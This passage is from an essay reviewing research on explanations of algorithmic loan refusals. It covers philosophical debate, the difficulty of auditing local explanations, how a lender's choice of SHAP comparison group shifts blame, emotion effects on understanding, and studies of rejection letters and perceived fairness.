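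The loan does not fit this scheme neatly because it raises two different questions. Lai and colleagues treat repayment as a fact that becomes known in time, while Robbins treats the refusal as a judgment that nothing can verify. Whether a borrower will repay is a matter of fact, but when the bank sets its threshold, it chooses how likely repayment must be before it lends.

Robbins also exaggerates how little anyone can know about an explanation's accuracy when he likens an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody can read. Researchers can test explanations, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with LIME and Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. These tests require access to the model, so a bank or a regulator can run them but the applicant cannot. Robbins's argument also leaves out models simple enough to read directly, such as the invented lender's.

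Someone can know that race must not count against a loan applicant without knowing how to write a complete lending policy. Robbins therefore assumed too much in an earlier paper, which argued that an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that these people could write ordinary rules instead of using machine learning.

The best reply to Robbins is that he writes about the purposes of the user, who is responsible for an output and must decide whether to endorse it. The applicant has no such decision to make. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, had already built a case on an interest of the person subject to the decision, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Roughly, this is the ability to put one's interests and values to the people who decide, and to adapt to their rules. She argues that this ability is morally important in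 hierarchical institutions that people have not chosen to deal with, and that protecting it requires rule-based explanations of both what caused a decision and what justifies it.

An applicant can use the reason for a refusal even if she cannot verify that the refusal was correct. If she learns that a missed payment counted against her, she can dispute the record or point out that she was in hospital that month. Recipients also have interests in explanations beyond self-advocacy. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* defends explanations for the sake of decision makers, but it lists legitimacy, autonomy and shared decision-making among the reasons others have given on behalf of recipients.

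Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important moral purposes, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) suggests justifying opaque models instead of explaining them, by giving good reasons for what they do, whether or not those reasons produced the output. This might satisfy an applicant who wonders why an address should count at all, but it would be useless to one whose file contains somebody else's missed payment, because her refusal could be a mistake even if the model were justified.

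So explanations can have ethical value, at least for their recipients, contrary to what Robbins claims. But a recipient can only use reasons that are true, and the applicant has to rely on the lender to give true ones.

### One case and no view of the model

The applicant cannot run the model. They have only one decision and one explanation of it, and almost any account of how the model reached a refusal would be consistent with both.

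She could compare letters with other applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much this would help. They treat an explanation as a region around the person's case together with a simple rule that should match the model inside that region, for example "among applicants much like you, the lender refuses those who earn less than €35,000". To test the rule, a group has to find other applicants inside the region and see whether their decisions follow it. If the rule and the model disagree too often there, the explanation is bad. The group tries to estimate how many of the lender's explanations are bad.

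The number of letters needed depends on the size of the regions. Suppose a region covers one applicant in 100,000. A consumer organisation that collected 10,000 letters would expect to find 0.1 other people in that region, so it would usually have no other letter to compare. When a model uses many features, the regions are often exponentially small. The researchers conclude that groups of users can never audit the explanations they receive in such settings, and they see no alternative to an outside auditor with more access to the model. Even if an audit showed that the rules fit the decisions, the explanations could still be misleading.

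The result covers LIME, gradient methods and a rule-based method called Anchors, but not Shapley values, which do not come with a region. It is less discouraging for simple models, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditing is possible when the regions are reasonably large.

### An explainer with opposed interests

The applicant has more need of an audit because the lender's interests differ from hers. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that most technical work on explanations assumes a cooperative setting. When a team debugs its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. A bank that rejects an applicant knows she may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to challenge. Concern for its reputation may not restrain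 it much, because losing her trust matters less if she never applies there again.

The bank would not even have to lie. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Many summaries of what it did are defensible, and whoever provides the explanation can choose among them.

The explanation a person receives can depend on the choice of attribution method and model. The researchers applied four attribution methods to the same prediction about one person's income, and the methods gave different results for which features mattered most. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction 94% of the time, yet SHAP could give different explanations even when their predictions matched. A bank with two equally accurate models could therefore pick the one with the more convenient explanations.

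Counterfactual explanations leave just as much room for choice. On a well-known German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of model yielded more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For one typical person, fewer than half of these also changed the decision of a second model that had originally reached the same decision as the first.

SHAP also requires choosing whom to compare the applicant with. In a small artificial example, Bordt and colleagues moved nearly all of an attribution from one feature to another by changing the comparison group. The invented lender can do the same. Suppose it compares the applicant with people on similar incomes. On average, they earn €30,000, have missed 0.2 payments, ask for €10,000, have lived at their address for six years and score 34 points.

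| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants on similar incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | −10 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −9 | −12 |
| Years at current address | −8 | 0 |
| Amount requested | −2.5 | −5 |
| Total | −29.5 | −17 |

Her low income is the main reason for the refusal when she is compared with all applicants. If she is compared only with people on similar incomes, income is no longer a reason, and the refusal seems to result from her own conduct and from asking for too much. The model, the threshold and her 17 points are the same in both columns, and the arithmetic is correct in both. A lender that feared complaints about turning away poorer customers would obviously prefer the second comparison. It would have much less freedom to choose between explanations if it published its points and its threshold.

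All this shows only what a bank could do. A bank might use a method simply because it came with the software, and it partly shares the applicant's interests, since it loses business when it rejects someone who would have repaid. But the applicant cannot tell whether the bank chose the method for an innocent reason or because it suited the bank.

Bordt and colleagues advise outside examiners to ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions. An examiner who can submit made-up applications can see whether the model treats men and women differently without relying on the bank's account of why. The applicant has no such access and may have only the explanation to go on.

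### What affected people ask

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what people want explained about algorithmic decisions by letting them ask whatever they liked. They interviewed 24 people in German who might be subject to such decisions or work with the systems behind them, all with little or no experience of AI. Half discussed an algorithm built to predict the job prospects of unemployed people in Austria, which the employment agency never deployed. Six of these participants were employment counsellors, and the others were or had been looking for work. The other half, mostly retired, discussed a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall.

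Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could question the interviewer for two periods of 15 minutes, and the interviewer answered aloud from prepared information. In the second period, they also had a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners. The researchers sorted the participants' questions into four categories:

| Category | Number of questions | What people asked about |
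|---|---|---|
| System context | 69 | Why anyone wants the system, who is responsible for it, whether it is right to use it |
| System usage | 89 | How people operate it, how it affects relations between them, how they can correct it |
| Data | 43 | What data the developers used, where it came from, whether it is safe |
| System specifications | 187 | Which features count, what the system can do, what mistakes it makes |

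The totals make the participants look more interested in technical matters than they were. They asked most of their questions about data, and many of those about specifications, only after the interviewer had given them the practitioners' list. But they asked most of their 31 questions about features, 28 of which were about the employment algorithm, before seeing the list. This supports giving people something like feature attribution, although they also wanted to know why a feature was included at all, which attributions do not show.

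Many of their questions had nothing to do with the calculation. Counsellors wanted to know whether they could still form their own impression of a person over several conversations. One job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis done on them and asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" Several people asked how the algorithm would handle their own case.

People who saw high risks in a system tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The wristband won eleven of twelve votes, whereas the employment algorithm lost six to five, with one abstention. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of expert views on explanations under European data protection law, similarly suggests that people may demand less explanation of a decision in their favour, though they might still want to verify that it was lawful and accurate.

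After hearing the answers, four participants rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower, while nine became more confident in their vote. A lower rating is not necessarily a bad sign, because a person who learns more may notice how much they still don't know. One participant said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Several knew they were missing something but could not say what, so they had no question to ask. Others wanted to rely on someone else's judgment, and one asked whether the interviewer would have voted for the system.

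With 24 participants and two systems, the counts are a rough guide at most. The participants were also asking about whether to adopt a system, not about a decision it had already made. None of them had just received a refusal letter, and they had half an hour with someone whose job was to answer their questions.

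## How emotion affects what people take from an explanation

The loan applicant reads her explanation along with bad news, unlike the people Schmude and colleagues interviewed. She may have been worried about money before she opened the letter, the refusal will probably upset her, and a line about her missed payment may upset her again. These feelings mix in real life, but they have different causes, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

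Psychologists describe a feeling by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how intense it is). Terror and delight are both high in arousal. Researchers at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany have studied how arousal affects people who get advice from a program. In studies of rejected job applicants, recruitment psychologists have mostly asked how the applicants feel afterwards.

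### A robot that explains your own answers

*Influence of prior and task-generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) examines whether emotion changes how well people remember and understand an explanation about themselves. Participants first answered questions about such things as their gender, political orientation, health, satisfaction with life and worries about money. Each answer added one point or none to a score for willingness to take risks, so the model was even simpler than the invented lender's. One group then spent five minutes reliving a real event that had frightened them, and the other relived one that had made them happy.

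Next, participants chose how much risk to take in a lottery. A virtual robot called Flobi suggested a level of risk based on their score and went through their answers one at a time, a spoken form of feature attribution. It told some of them, for example, "Because your political orientation is rather left, you are presumably less risk-friendly." Participants could then change their choice. Finally, they named the features they remembered and indicated whether each had pushed Flobi's estimate of them up or down.

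Of the 49 people who took part, six had missing data, which left 20 in the fear group and 23 in the happiness group. The researchers recorded heart-rate variability with a sensor and filmed the participants' faces, and a program called EmoNet estimated arousal from the video. They counted an emotional reaction whenever

(current arousal − running average) / running standard deviation > 2.5

with the average and standard deviation taken over half a second. They report no results for heart rate, so everything they found about reactions rests on faces.

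| | Remembering which features Flobi mentioned | Remembering which way each feature counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fear or happiness beforehand | No detectable effect (p = .749) | No detectable effect (p = .171) |
| Facial reactions during the explanation | Somewhat worse, not significant (p = .090) | Worse (p = .022) |

The top row is weak evidence that an earlier mood does no harm. The happiness group did not report feeling better than the fear group. The fear group reported more arousal, but its median was only 2 on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5, compared with 1 for the happiness group. So the experiment compared slightly tense people with calm people, and neither group resembles an applicant who fears losing her flat.

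Reactions have a moderate effect on understanding. Each reaction multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.73, which would lower a 70% chance of getting a feature right to about 63%. The effect was somewhat larger in an earlier version with 24 students, which Richter and colleagues (2025) released under almost the same title. The two versions differ on which features provoked the most reactions. In the smaller sample, they were gender and having been even-tempered over the past four weeks. In the larger one, they were even temper and current life satisfaction, each of which provoked a reaction in nearly 60% of participants. The evidence for a general link between reactions and poorer understanding is therefore stronger than the evidence about which features provoke reactions.

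A reaction recorded by facial software doesn't show that the emotion came first, because someone who has failed to follow an explanation may frown, and the software could count the frown as a reaction. Facial software has also missed differences. *Human Factors in XAI*, Lammert's 2025 doctoral dissertation from Paderborn, describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which anxious participants' heart rates rose more than happy participants' did, but a program that read their faces could not tell the groups apart.

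Participants were unusually likely to remember that Flobi had mentioned their worries about their economic situation, but also unusually likely to be wrong about which way those worries had counted. This is especially relevant to a loan letter, because an applicant could remember that a sensitive subject came up and still get the explanation backwards. Testing only which reasons she remembered would not reveal the mistake.

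Because of a programming mistake, Flobi told most participants the wrong thing about one feature, their attitude towards the future, which created an unplanned test. Afterwards, 80% of the fear group gave an answer that agreed with the mistake, compared with 57% of the happiness group. That would matter to an applicant, because an error in her own file is one of the few things an explanation lets her catch. Richter and colleagues also looked at all the features that participants had said aloud were wrong, rightly or not. The fear group understood those less well (p = .040), and the researchers suggest that noticing an error pushed arousal too high in people who were already tense.

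The two results don't fit together well. The researchers compared each answer with what Flobi had said, so a participant who agreed with the robot's mistake would seem to have understood better than one who silently corrected it. The researchers had also suspected that an apparent error would draw attention and so be remembered. The happiness group recalled almost twice as many of the features it had objected to, but the difference was not significant.

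### Arousal and taking advice

Participants in the lottery experiments can ignore the program's recommendation, so the researchers can also measure whether emotion changes what people do with an explanation. In one experiment in Lammert's dissertation, participants made a choice, received a recommendation, and could then revise their choice. Some got no explanation, while others saw the three most important features, all the features, a remark that emotions might be influencing their decision, or just a recommendation in an authoritative tone.

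The researchers split the participants at the median level of arousal. The more aroused half followed the recommendation more closely when it came with three features, or with the remark about emotions, than when it came with no explanation. The calmer half followed it more closely with no explanation than with three features. The pleasantness of participants' emotions made no consistent difference.

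A newer experiment complicates this. *Between excitement and composure*, a Paderborn University press release, describes the experiment, which Thommes, Lammert and Pape report in a paper for a conference in July 2026. The 73 participants put themselves into different emotional states by imagining particular situations, then worked on a task that had no solution for one group. The researchers asked them how they felt and measured their heart rates. People with low or high arousal were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation than people in between.

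The earlier experiment could not have found this, because a split at the median puts moderately aroused people into both halves.

Pape takes the result as a sign that moderately aroused people scrutinise recommendations more critically. He may be right, but people might also follow advice less often because they are irritated, even when the advice is good. An experiment that mixed good and bad recommendations would distinguish these explanations, since critical readers should reject mainly the bad ones.

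Anger is probably closer to what a refused applicant feels. In *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*, Lammert (2025) made online participants angry before they received a recommendation. She had first told some of them to stay neutral and approach the experiment analytically. In her dissertation she reports that angry participants relied on the recommendation more when it came with an explanation, and more still if they had been told to stay neutral. Richter and colleagues describe the same experiment less favourably. They report that the instruction changed participants' emotions but was not strong enough to remove the bias from their decisions. Both accounts can be true, because relying more on a program improves decisions only if the program is right.

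### Explaining in response to emotion

If a reaction during an explanation is a sign of trouble, a system could watch for one and stop to help. Schütze, Richter and Wrede (2025), in *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model*, propose a way to do this. The system explains its features one at a time and can go through three steps for each:

1. **Arousal.** It monitors the user's face and heart rate. If nothing changes suddenly, it goes on to the next feature.
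2. **Understanding.** If something does change, it asks whether the user sees a problem. A language model then discusses the feature with her, and may repeat the point, rephrase it, draw a contrast or change the focus.
3. **Agreement.** It checks whether she has strong reservations about the feature. If she does, it can show her the result without that feature, or a counterfactual result.

An explanation can succeed even if the user disagrees with the system's output. Schütze and colleagues give the example of a system that rates a woman as less willing to take risks because of her gender, a rating that may reflect outdated data. They want her to know enough to decide for herself whether to accept it, and an objection may show that she understood the explanation.

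The paper does not test the model and leaves a controlled user study to future work. In 2026 Paderborn University still described "arousal-sensitive" systems as something its findings might help with later. Even without a test, the model has a visible weakness. Its first step uses the same facial spikes as the experiment above to decide who gets help, so a user who is confused but doesn't show it gets none.

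The model also depends on the user sitting in front of a camera and making the final choice herself. A lender that sends a letter can't see the applicant's face, and many applicants would object if it tried. The lender also won't drop the address question just because the applicant dislikes it. It could still use the second and third steps without sensors, by giving her someone to ask and by asking her whether any of the facts are wrong.

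### After an employer says no

The lottery players lost nothing when Flobi described them. Better evidence on the effects of an actual, or at least imagined, refusal comes from recruitment, where psychologists were studying rejection letters long before explaining AI became a concern.

Ployhart, Ryan and Bennett (1999), in *Explanations for selection decisions*, gave students scenarios in which they were accepted or rejected for a position. Some explanations justified the decision, some described the procedure, and some contained personal information. The researchers also varied whether the wording was sensitive. In general, personal information made the process seem fairer and improved the students' opinion of the organisation, but students playing rejected applicants thought worse of themselves.

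Sensitive wording strengthened both effects, including the harmful one. This may be because a considerate letter is harder to dismiss as the work of someone who didn't look properly, but the experiment does not establish the reason. An employer that measured only whether applicants found its letters fair would conclude that personal and sensitive letters were best, and would miss the harm.

Many employers seem to write to applicants kindly but without much information. In a master's thesis on letters from multinational companies to applicants they had not interviewed, Uoti found that the letters were generally sensitively worded but mostly told the applicant little. A significant number came from a no-reply address.

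Students who imagine a rejection may not feel it much. Schinkel, van Vianen and van Dierendonck (2013), in *Selection Fairness and Outcomes*, measured the well-being of actual applicants before the interview and after the outcome. Applicants who got the job felt best when they thought the outcome was fair, while those who were rejected felt best when they thought it was unfair, perhaps because believing that the employer chose badly protected them from believing that they were not good enough.

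People differ in how readily they use this protection. *Applicant reactions to rejection* (2011) reports two studies of attributional style, a person's habitual way of explaining what happens to them. Optimists tend to attribute failure to circumstances, and pessimists to themselves. Among rejected people who thought the outcome unfair, optimists had higher well-being. In the second study, feedback on their performance lowered rejected people's well-being and changed how fairness and attributional style interacted.

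For a recipient, feeling better can conflict with being better informed. An applicant who wrongly blames the bank may feel comforted and do nothing about the missed payment on her record, whereas learning the real reason may upset her but lead her to have the record corrected. Her well-being after the letter matters, but it is a poor measure of whether the explanation was useful.

### Whether a precise reason hurts more

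These results suggest that a more precise reason might hurt more, because it leaves the reader less room to blame something else. An applicant told "Your application did not reach the required score" can imagine that the formula was faulty, but if she is told "You missed a payment", she has little else to blame unless the record is wrong.

The evidence supports only the narrower idea that personal information in an explanation can harm self-perception. Ployhart and colleagues found this harm when they varied the kind of information in the explanation, but they did not compare a vague personal reason with a precise one. In the 2011 studies, feedback on the person's own performance caused the harm. These findings do not imply that a precise reason hurts when it isn't about the person. *Improving Applicants' Reactions to Rejection Letters* (Gilliland, Groth and colleagues, 2001) tested letters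 that gave a precise reason unrelated to the applicant, explaining that external conditions had led to a hiring freeze. It found strong support for these letters, and for letters that detailed the qualifications of the person who got the job. It measured perceived fairness, willingness to recommend the employer and whether people applied again, so its results concern applicants' relationship with the employer more than their view of themselves.

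People's reactions, then, seem to depend on whether the reason faults them personally. With feature attribution, this is partly up to the lender, whose choice of comparison group determines whether an applicant's low income or her missed payment is listed first. If the recruitment findings carry over to lending, a letter that lists the missed payment first should hurt more, because many people would rather hear that they earn too little than that they are unreliable.

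Being compared with other people may also upset applicants. Feeney, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Simulated job applicant test-taker reactions to rejection*, gave 181 people in a simulated job application feedback on their personality tests. Those who got only their own scores thought the feedback fairer and were more likely to recommend the organisation than those who learned how they compared with others. SHAP also compares the applicant with other people, while a plain column of points does not. Feeney and colleagues did not test attributions, and a personality score is more intimate than a postal address, so their result is only a reason to try both kinds of letter.

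### Refusal by a machine and refusal by a person

Research that Lammert cites found that people often see algorithmic decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones. The difference appeared in management tasks that seem to need human judgment, where people found it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them. For more mechanical tasks, they reacted much the same to algorithmic and human decisions.

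People's reactions to a decision depend partly on whether they got what they wanted. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how consumers react to decisions about themselves, such as the outcome of an application. Contrary to managers' predictions, consumers were less pleased by an acceptance from an algorithm than by one from a person, but the difference shrank for rejections. Penn Today's article on the research describes customers as equally unhappy with a rejection from either.

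Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, gives a reason in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms?* People who get bad news blame whoever made the decision, whether a person or a machine. They use different strategies for each, but both place the blame outside themselves, which protects their self-worth.

*For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 participants, in which people who faced an unfavourable decision thought an AI fairer than a human and reacted less negatively to it. This doesn't quite match the finding that people were equally unhappy with both, and the difference may come from the kinds of decision each team used. Neither result supports the assumption that people react worse to a refusal when it comes from a machine.

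If Puntoni is right, the explanation may matter more than who or what made the decision. An applicant refused by an algorithm without explanation can easily blame the algorithm. Shifting the blame is harder when she is given an accurate list of her own shortcomings, and it makes little difference to her who or what compiled it. However, these studies compared decision makers, so a direct test would have to vary both the decision maker and the explanation.

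### From people taking advice to people refused a loan

The experiments put their participants in quite different positions:

| Work | Position of the participants | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues | Users advised on a lottery | Memory and understanding |
| Lammert | Users advised on a lottery | Mainly reliance on the advice, and trust |
| Paderborn University | Users receiving recommendations | Whether they followed them |
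| Ployhart and colleagues | Students imagining a hiring decision | Fairness, view of self, view of the organisation |
| Feeney and colleagues | Test-takers in a simulated application | Fairness and intentions towards the organisation |
| Schinkel and colleagues | Real applicants with a real outcome | Well-being and the employer's appeal |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Consumers accepted or rejected | Reactions to the decision |

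None of these studies tested whether someone who has just been refused understands the reason less well because she is upset. Researchers measured understanding only in studies where nobody was refused anything, and in studies of refusal they measured feelings and opinions instead.

The link between emotional reactions and poorer understanding is the finding most likely to carry over from lottery players to loan applicants. Both have much the same task of remembering whether a fact counted for or against them, and applicants' feelings are presumably stronger. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because applicants also have far more reason to concentrate.

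The findings on advice apply poorly here, because the applicant cannot ignore a refusal. Her closest equivalent to taking advice is accepting the stated reason without checking it. If high arousal makes people go along with what an AI tells them, a very upset applicant might leave a false entry unchallenged. But Flobi was offering help, whereas the bank has just turned her down, so she could just as easily be angry enough to disbelieve an accurate letter.

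The recruitment findings concern people told of a decision about themselves, but an employer's rejection is a judgment of their ability, which a refusal over low income need not be. A refusal over missed payments is probably closer to an employer's rejection, because it reflects on the applicant's conduct.

An applicant who receives a letter has an advantage over Flobi's listeners, who heard each explanation once and were tested soon afterwards. If she is too upset to take the letter in at first, she can reread it days later or show it to a calmer friend. But an applicant who sees her reasons only once, on a web page she cannot save, is in much the same position as Flobi's listeners.

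## How explanations affect judgments of fairness and respect

Being upset by a decision is different from thinking it unfair. A loan applicant may be upset by a refusal she thinks fair, or stay calm because she hardly needed the money and still think the bank treated her badly. Psychologists have studied judgments of fairness since the 1970s, mostly by asking employees about their employers' decisions. They found early on that these judgments depend on more than whether the decision favours the person making them.

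Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of justice, meaning what people perceive as fair, whether or not a judge would agree. The definitions below come from *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), which took them from research on human decisions and applied them to algorithms.

| Kind of justice | What the person judges | What the loan applicant might ask |
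|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Whether people get the outcomes they deserve | Do I deserve to be turned down? |
| Procedural | The process and logic behind the decision | Should one missed payment cost 15 points? |
| Interactional | Whether the decision makers show dignity and respect | Did the bank treat me as a person? |
| Informational | Whether the explanation is candid, thorough and suited to the person | Is this the real reason, and can I follow it? |

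Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, reviewed 183 studies and found that these judgments are moderately to highly related, though each helps predict how fair people find a decision. The judgments can also differ. An applicant might admire the candor of a lender's letter but think the procedure is unfair because she learned from the letter that the lender counts her address.

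### Accepting a bad outcome

The usual argument for explaining a refusal is that it lets people see how the organisation decided, and that people who see a fair process are more willing to accept a result they dislike. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed 45 independent samples and found that a procedure's fairness was more closely tied to people's reactions when the outcome was bad, presumably because people who get what they want have less reason to ask how the decision was made.

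According to Brockner, in *High procedural fairness*, an outcome has more effect on how people see themselves when the procedure seems fair, so a refusal does more damage. This fits the finding that rejected job applicants felt best when they thought the outcome was unfair.

*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combines the results of 54 independent samples and reports that explanations strongly affect people's judgments of fairness and their responses to a decision. Explanations helped more after unfavourable outcomes, and in settings where a decision had practical, relational or moral consequences. A loan refusal is unfavourable and has practical consequences, so it seems to be a case where explanations help most.

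Their most quoted figure is that employees are about 43% less likely to retaliate against a decision if they get an adequate explanation. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) note in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* that retaliation here includes theft, but also anger, stress, blame and complaints. An employer may be glad of fewer complaints, but if the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to somebody else, she should complain, and an explanation that leads her not to has harmed her.

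### Excuses and justifications

Shaw and colleagues also found that excuses worked better than justifications, although both were associated with more positive responses than no explanation. In this research, someone giving an excuse admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that the law forbids lending her that much on her income. Someone giving a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was not so bad, or that it served a higher goal. The lender might instead write that it turns down risky applications to keep interest rates low for everyone.

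PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press report on the research, gives John Shaw's reasoning that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. In his account, a good excuse shows that nothing else was possible, so people have no alternative to compare with the outcome. After a justification, they can still ask whether the organisation should have acted differently.

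A bank can blame the computer for an algorithmic refusal, but this is a poor excuse because somebody at the bank chose the threshold. It may also fail to make the refusal seem fairer. Bobocel and Zdaniuk conclude that explanations improve reactions only if people find them adequate and sincere. In one experiment they describe, observers thought a diversity policy less fair after an inadequate excuse than after no explanation. In another, people who received a bad outcome with a polite message or an apology, but no substance, thought the outcome less fair than people who received no message, and were more likely to suspect manipulation. Many of the considerate but uninformative rejection letters that Uoti collected may therefore leave people feeling less fairly treated than no letter would.

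In most of the studies that Bobocel and Zdaniuk reviewed, people judged explanations of events that had affected them personally, such as layoffs. That makes this older research more relevant to the applicant than much of the newer work on algorithms. However, employees know their managers and can often talk to them. In one experiment, the features that make an explanation seem adequate mattered more when people heard the explanation than when they read it, so a letter may achieve less than the overall results suggest.

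### Four ways to explain a refusal

Binns and colleagues tested whether the style of an explanation affects how fair an algorithmic decision seems. They wrote cases in which a fictional person got a bad outcome in one of five situations: applying for a loan, seeking a promotion, buying car insurance, being moved off an overbooked flight, or having a bank account frozen on suspicion of money laundering.

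One case concerned Sarah, a 35-year-old driver whom an insurer's computer had refused its cheapest rate. The four styles of explanation looked like this:

| Style | What Sarah learned |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Her age and experience greatly lowered her predicted risk of an accident, while her night driving and mileage raised it |
| Sensitivity | She would have qualified if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night, or at most 700 miles a month |
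| Case-based | Claire, a similar customer, had an accident the following year |
| Demographic | 29% of female drivers and 26% of regular night drivers qualified |

Input influence is a form of feature attribution, and sensitivity is a form of counterfactual explanation.

In the first study, 19 people in a British city thought aloud as they judged 15 cases. Several disliked judging a person by statistics. One, reading about a man's chances, called it "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another objected to comparing an applicant with other people because "he isn't the same person". Some were more comfortable with predictions based on a person's own past. One participant agreed with refusing a loan to a man with existing debts because the man had already shown he could not pay.

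Participants also cared about proportion. One accepted that a loan applicant's debts were relevant but thought that a score of minus 7 for them was too much. The participant could object to the score because the attribution showed it, but had only a sense of what was reasonable to judge it by. Others endorsed a refusal more readily if the person could have done something differently. Langer and Valera later took up this idea with their loan letters.

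The researchers then ran two online experiments in which participants rated, among other things, whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. In the larger one, 325 people judged 12 cases each, and each participant saw only one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference, except to ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, in the loan cases, of how fair the process was, where the result was borderline (p = .046). The reported tests compare the four styles with one another, so they don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

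In the other experiment, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each with a different style of explanation. Here the style affected ratings of the process and the factors for both loans and insurance, but it affected ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome only for loans. The case-based explanation got the lowest ratings, most consistently when compared with the sensitivity explanation.

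All four styles described systems that generalise from past customers, but some made this more obvious than others. The story about Claire puts another person at the centre of Sarah's case and wrongly suggests that one stranger's accident decided it. The sensitivity explanation mentions only Sarah's own driving. Participants may have preferred it partly because it hid the reliance on other customers that many of them objected to. A list of SHAP values also hides this reliance if the letter leaves out the averages behind the values.

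Most applicants get one letter from one lender, so the choice of style may not matter much to them. But the participants who saw only one style read it 12 times and, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge, may have stopped paying attention to it. An applicant who tries several banks is more like the participants who could compare styles.

The ratings were related roughly as we would expect from the argument for explaining refusals. People who thought the process was fair tended to think the outcome was deserved (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match). People who felt they understood the process also tended to think it was fair, but this relationship was weaker (0.40). These correlations don't show that understanding a process makes people think it is fair, because people who already agree with a decision may also feel that they understand how it was made.

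The researchers did not measure interactional justice in these experiments. When they tried out questions about it, such as whether people had been able to express their feelings, participants found them hard to interpret. Some made little sense when asked about a computer, and none of the participants had dealt with the bank or insurer themselves. The complaint about dignity in the paper's title therefore comes from the interviews and has no quantitative support.

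### Explanations, human checks and appeals

A real refusal may come with other things besides an explanation, such as a human check or a chance to appeal. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied all three at once. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional person whose loan application a bank had rejected. There were 24 versions of the story, which differed in four ways:

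- The bank either gave no explanation or told Kim how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result.
- The system either decided alone or passed cases to an employee when it was not confident.
- Kim could not contest the decision, could object and send new information, or could ask a different person to decide afresh.
- Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.

The researchers chose this combination of attributions and counterfactuals after it was the most popular of five options in a preliminary study with 58 people.

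Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness, with a partial eta squared of 0.22, meaning that they accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings not explained by the other factors. The chance to contest improved ratings of procedural fairness (0.14), and the kind of appeal Kim had made no detectable difference. The employee's check had no detectable effect on procedural fairness (p = .95), and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that it had none. The researchers found no sign that these results depended on whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

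The two positive results partly follow from what the ratings measured. Informational fairness was the average of four ratings, such as whether the bank's information was thorough, which an explanation should be expected to improve. Likewise, the chance to contest mostly raised the rating of whether a decision could be corrected. Explanations may do less to change how fair applicants find the decision as a whole. A one-point rise in informational fairness went with a rise of 0.27 points in overall fairness, compared with 0.87 points for procedural fairness. If these correlations reflect cause and effect, a lender that wants people to think its decisions are fair should improve its procedure before it improves the wording of its letters.

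Participants thought Kim had more of a voice in the process when an appeal was available, but their average ratings were still negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, the averages were −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send new information, and −0.65 when a person made a fresh decision. Many participants wanted Kim to be able to talk to somebody, and 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, whether or not the bank already had an employee checking cases. That employee reviewed doubtful cases without talking to Kim.

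Yurrita and colleagues also expected explanations to make people question the procedure, as explanations had in an earlier experiment, but they found no such effect. This may be because they left gender out of the facts the bank used, while the earlier experiment had included it. People who learn how a system works have less to object to if its inputs are ordinary, so the effect of an explanation probably depends on what it reveals.

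The participants judged what happened to Kim. The researchers deliberately told the story in the third person because people rate a decision as less fair when it goes against them, which could have hidden the effects under study. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an explanation, but it removes the personal stake that most distinguishes the applicant's position. The researchers say that people might react differently to their own refusal. Participants in this experiment, and in those of Binns and colleagues, were not asked to imagine that they had been refused, so they were closer to members of the public reading about somebody else's refusal.

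### Explanation as a sign of respect

An explanation might show respect even if it changes nothing. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports this idea from workshops that researchers at Google and the market research firm Ipsos held with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The researchers asked participants to choose between hypothetical systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and identifying suspects. The more accurate systems were less transparent, and the researchers sometimes exaggerated this trade-off to get people talking.

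Some participants said that explanations show respect or build good will, but participants had much more to say about practical uses, such as finding mistakes, preparing an appeal and learning how to do better next time. When they talked about respect, they were often thinking of a person explaining the decision, rather than a document. A Finnish participant wanted "someone who explains it empathically", not a machine that tells people they are bad.

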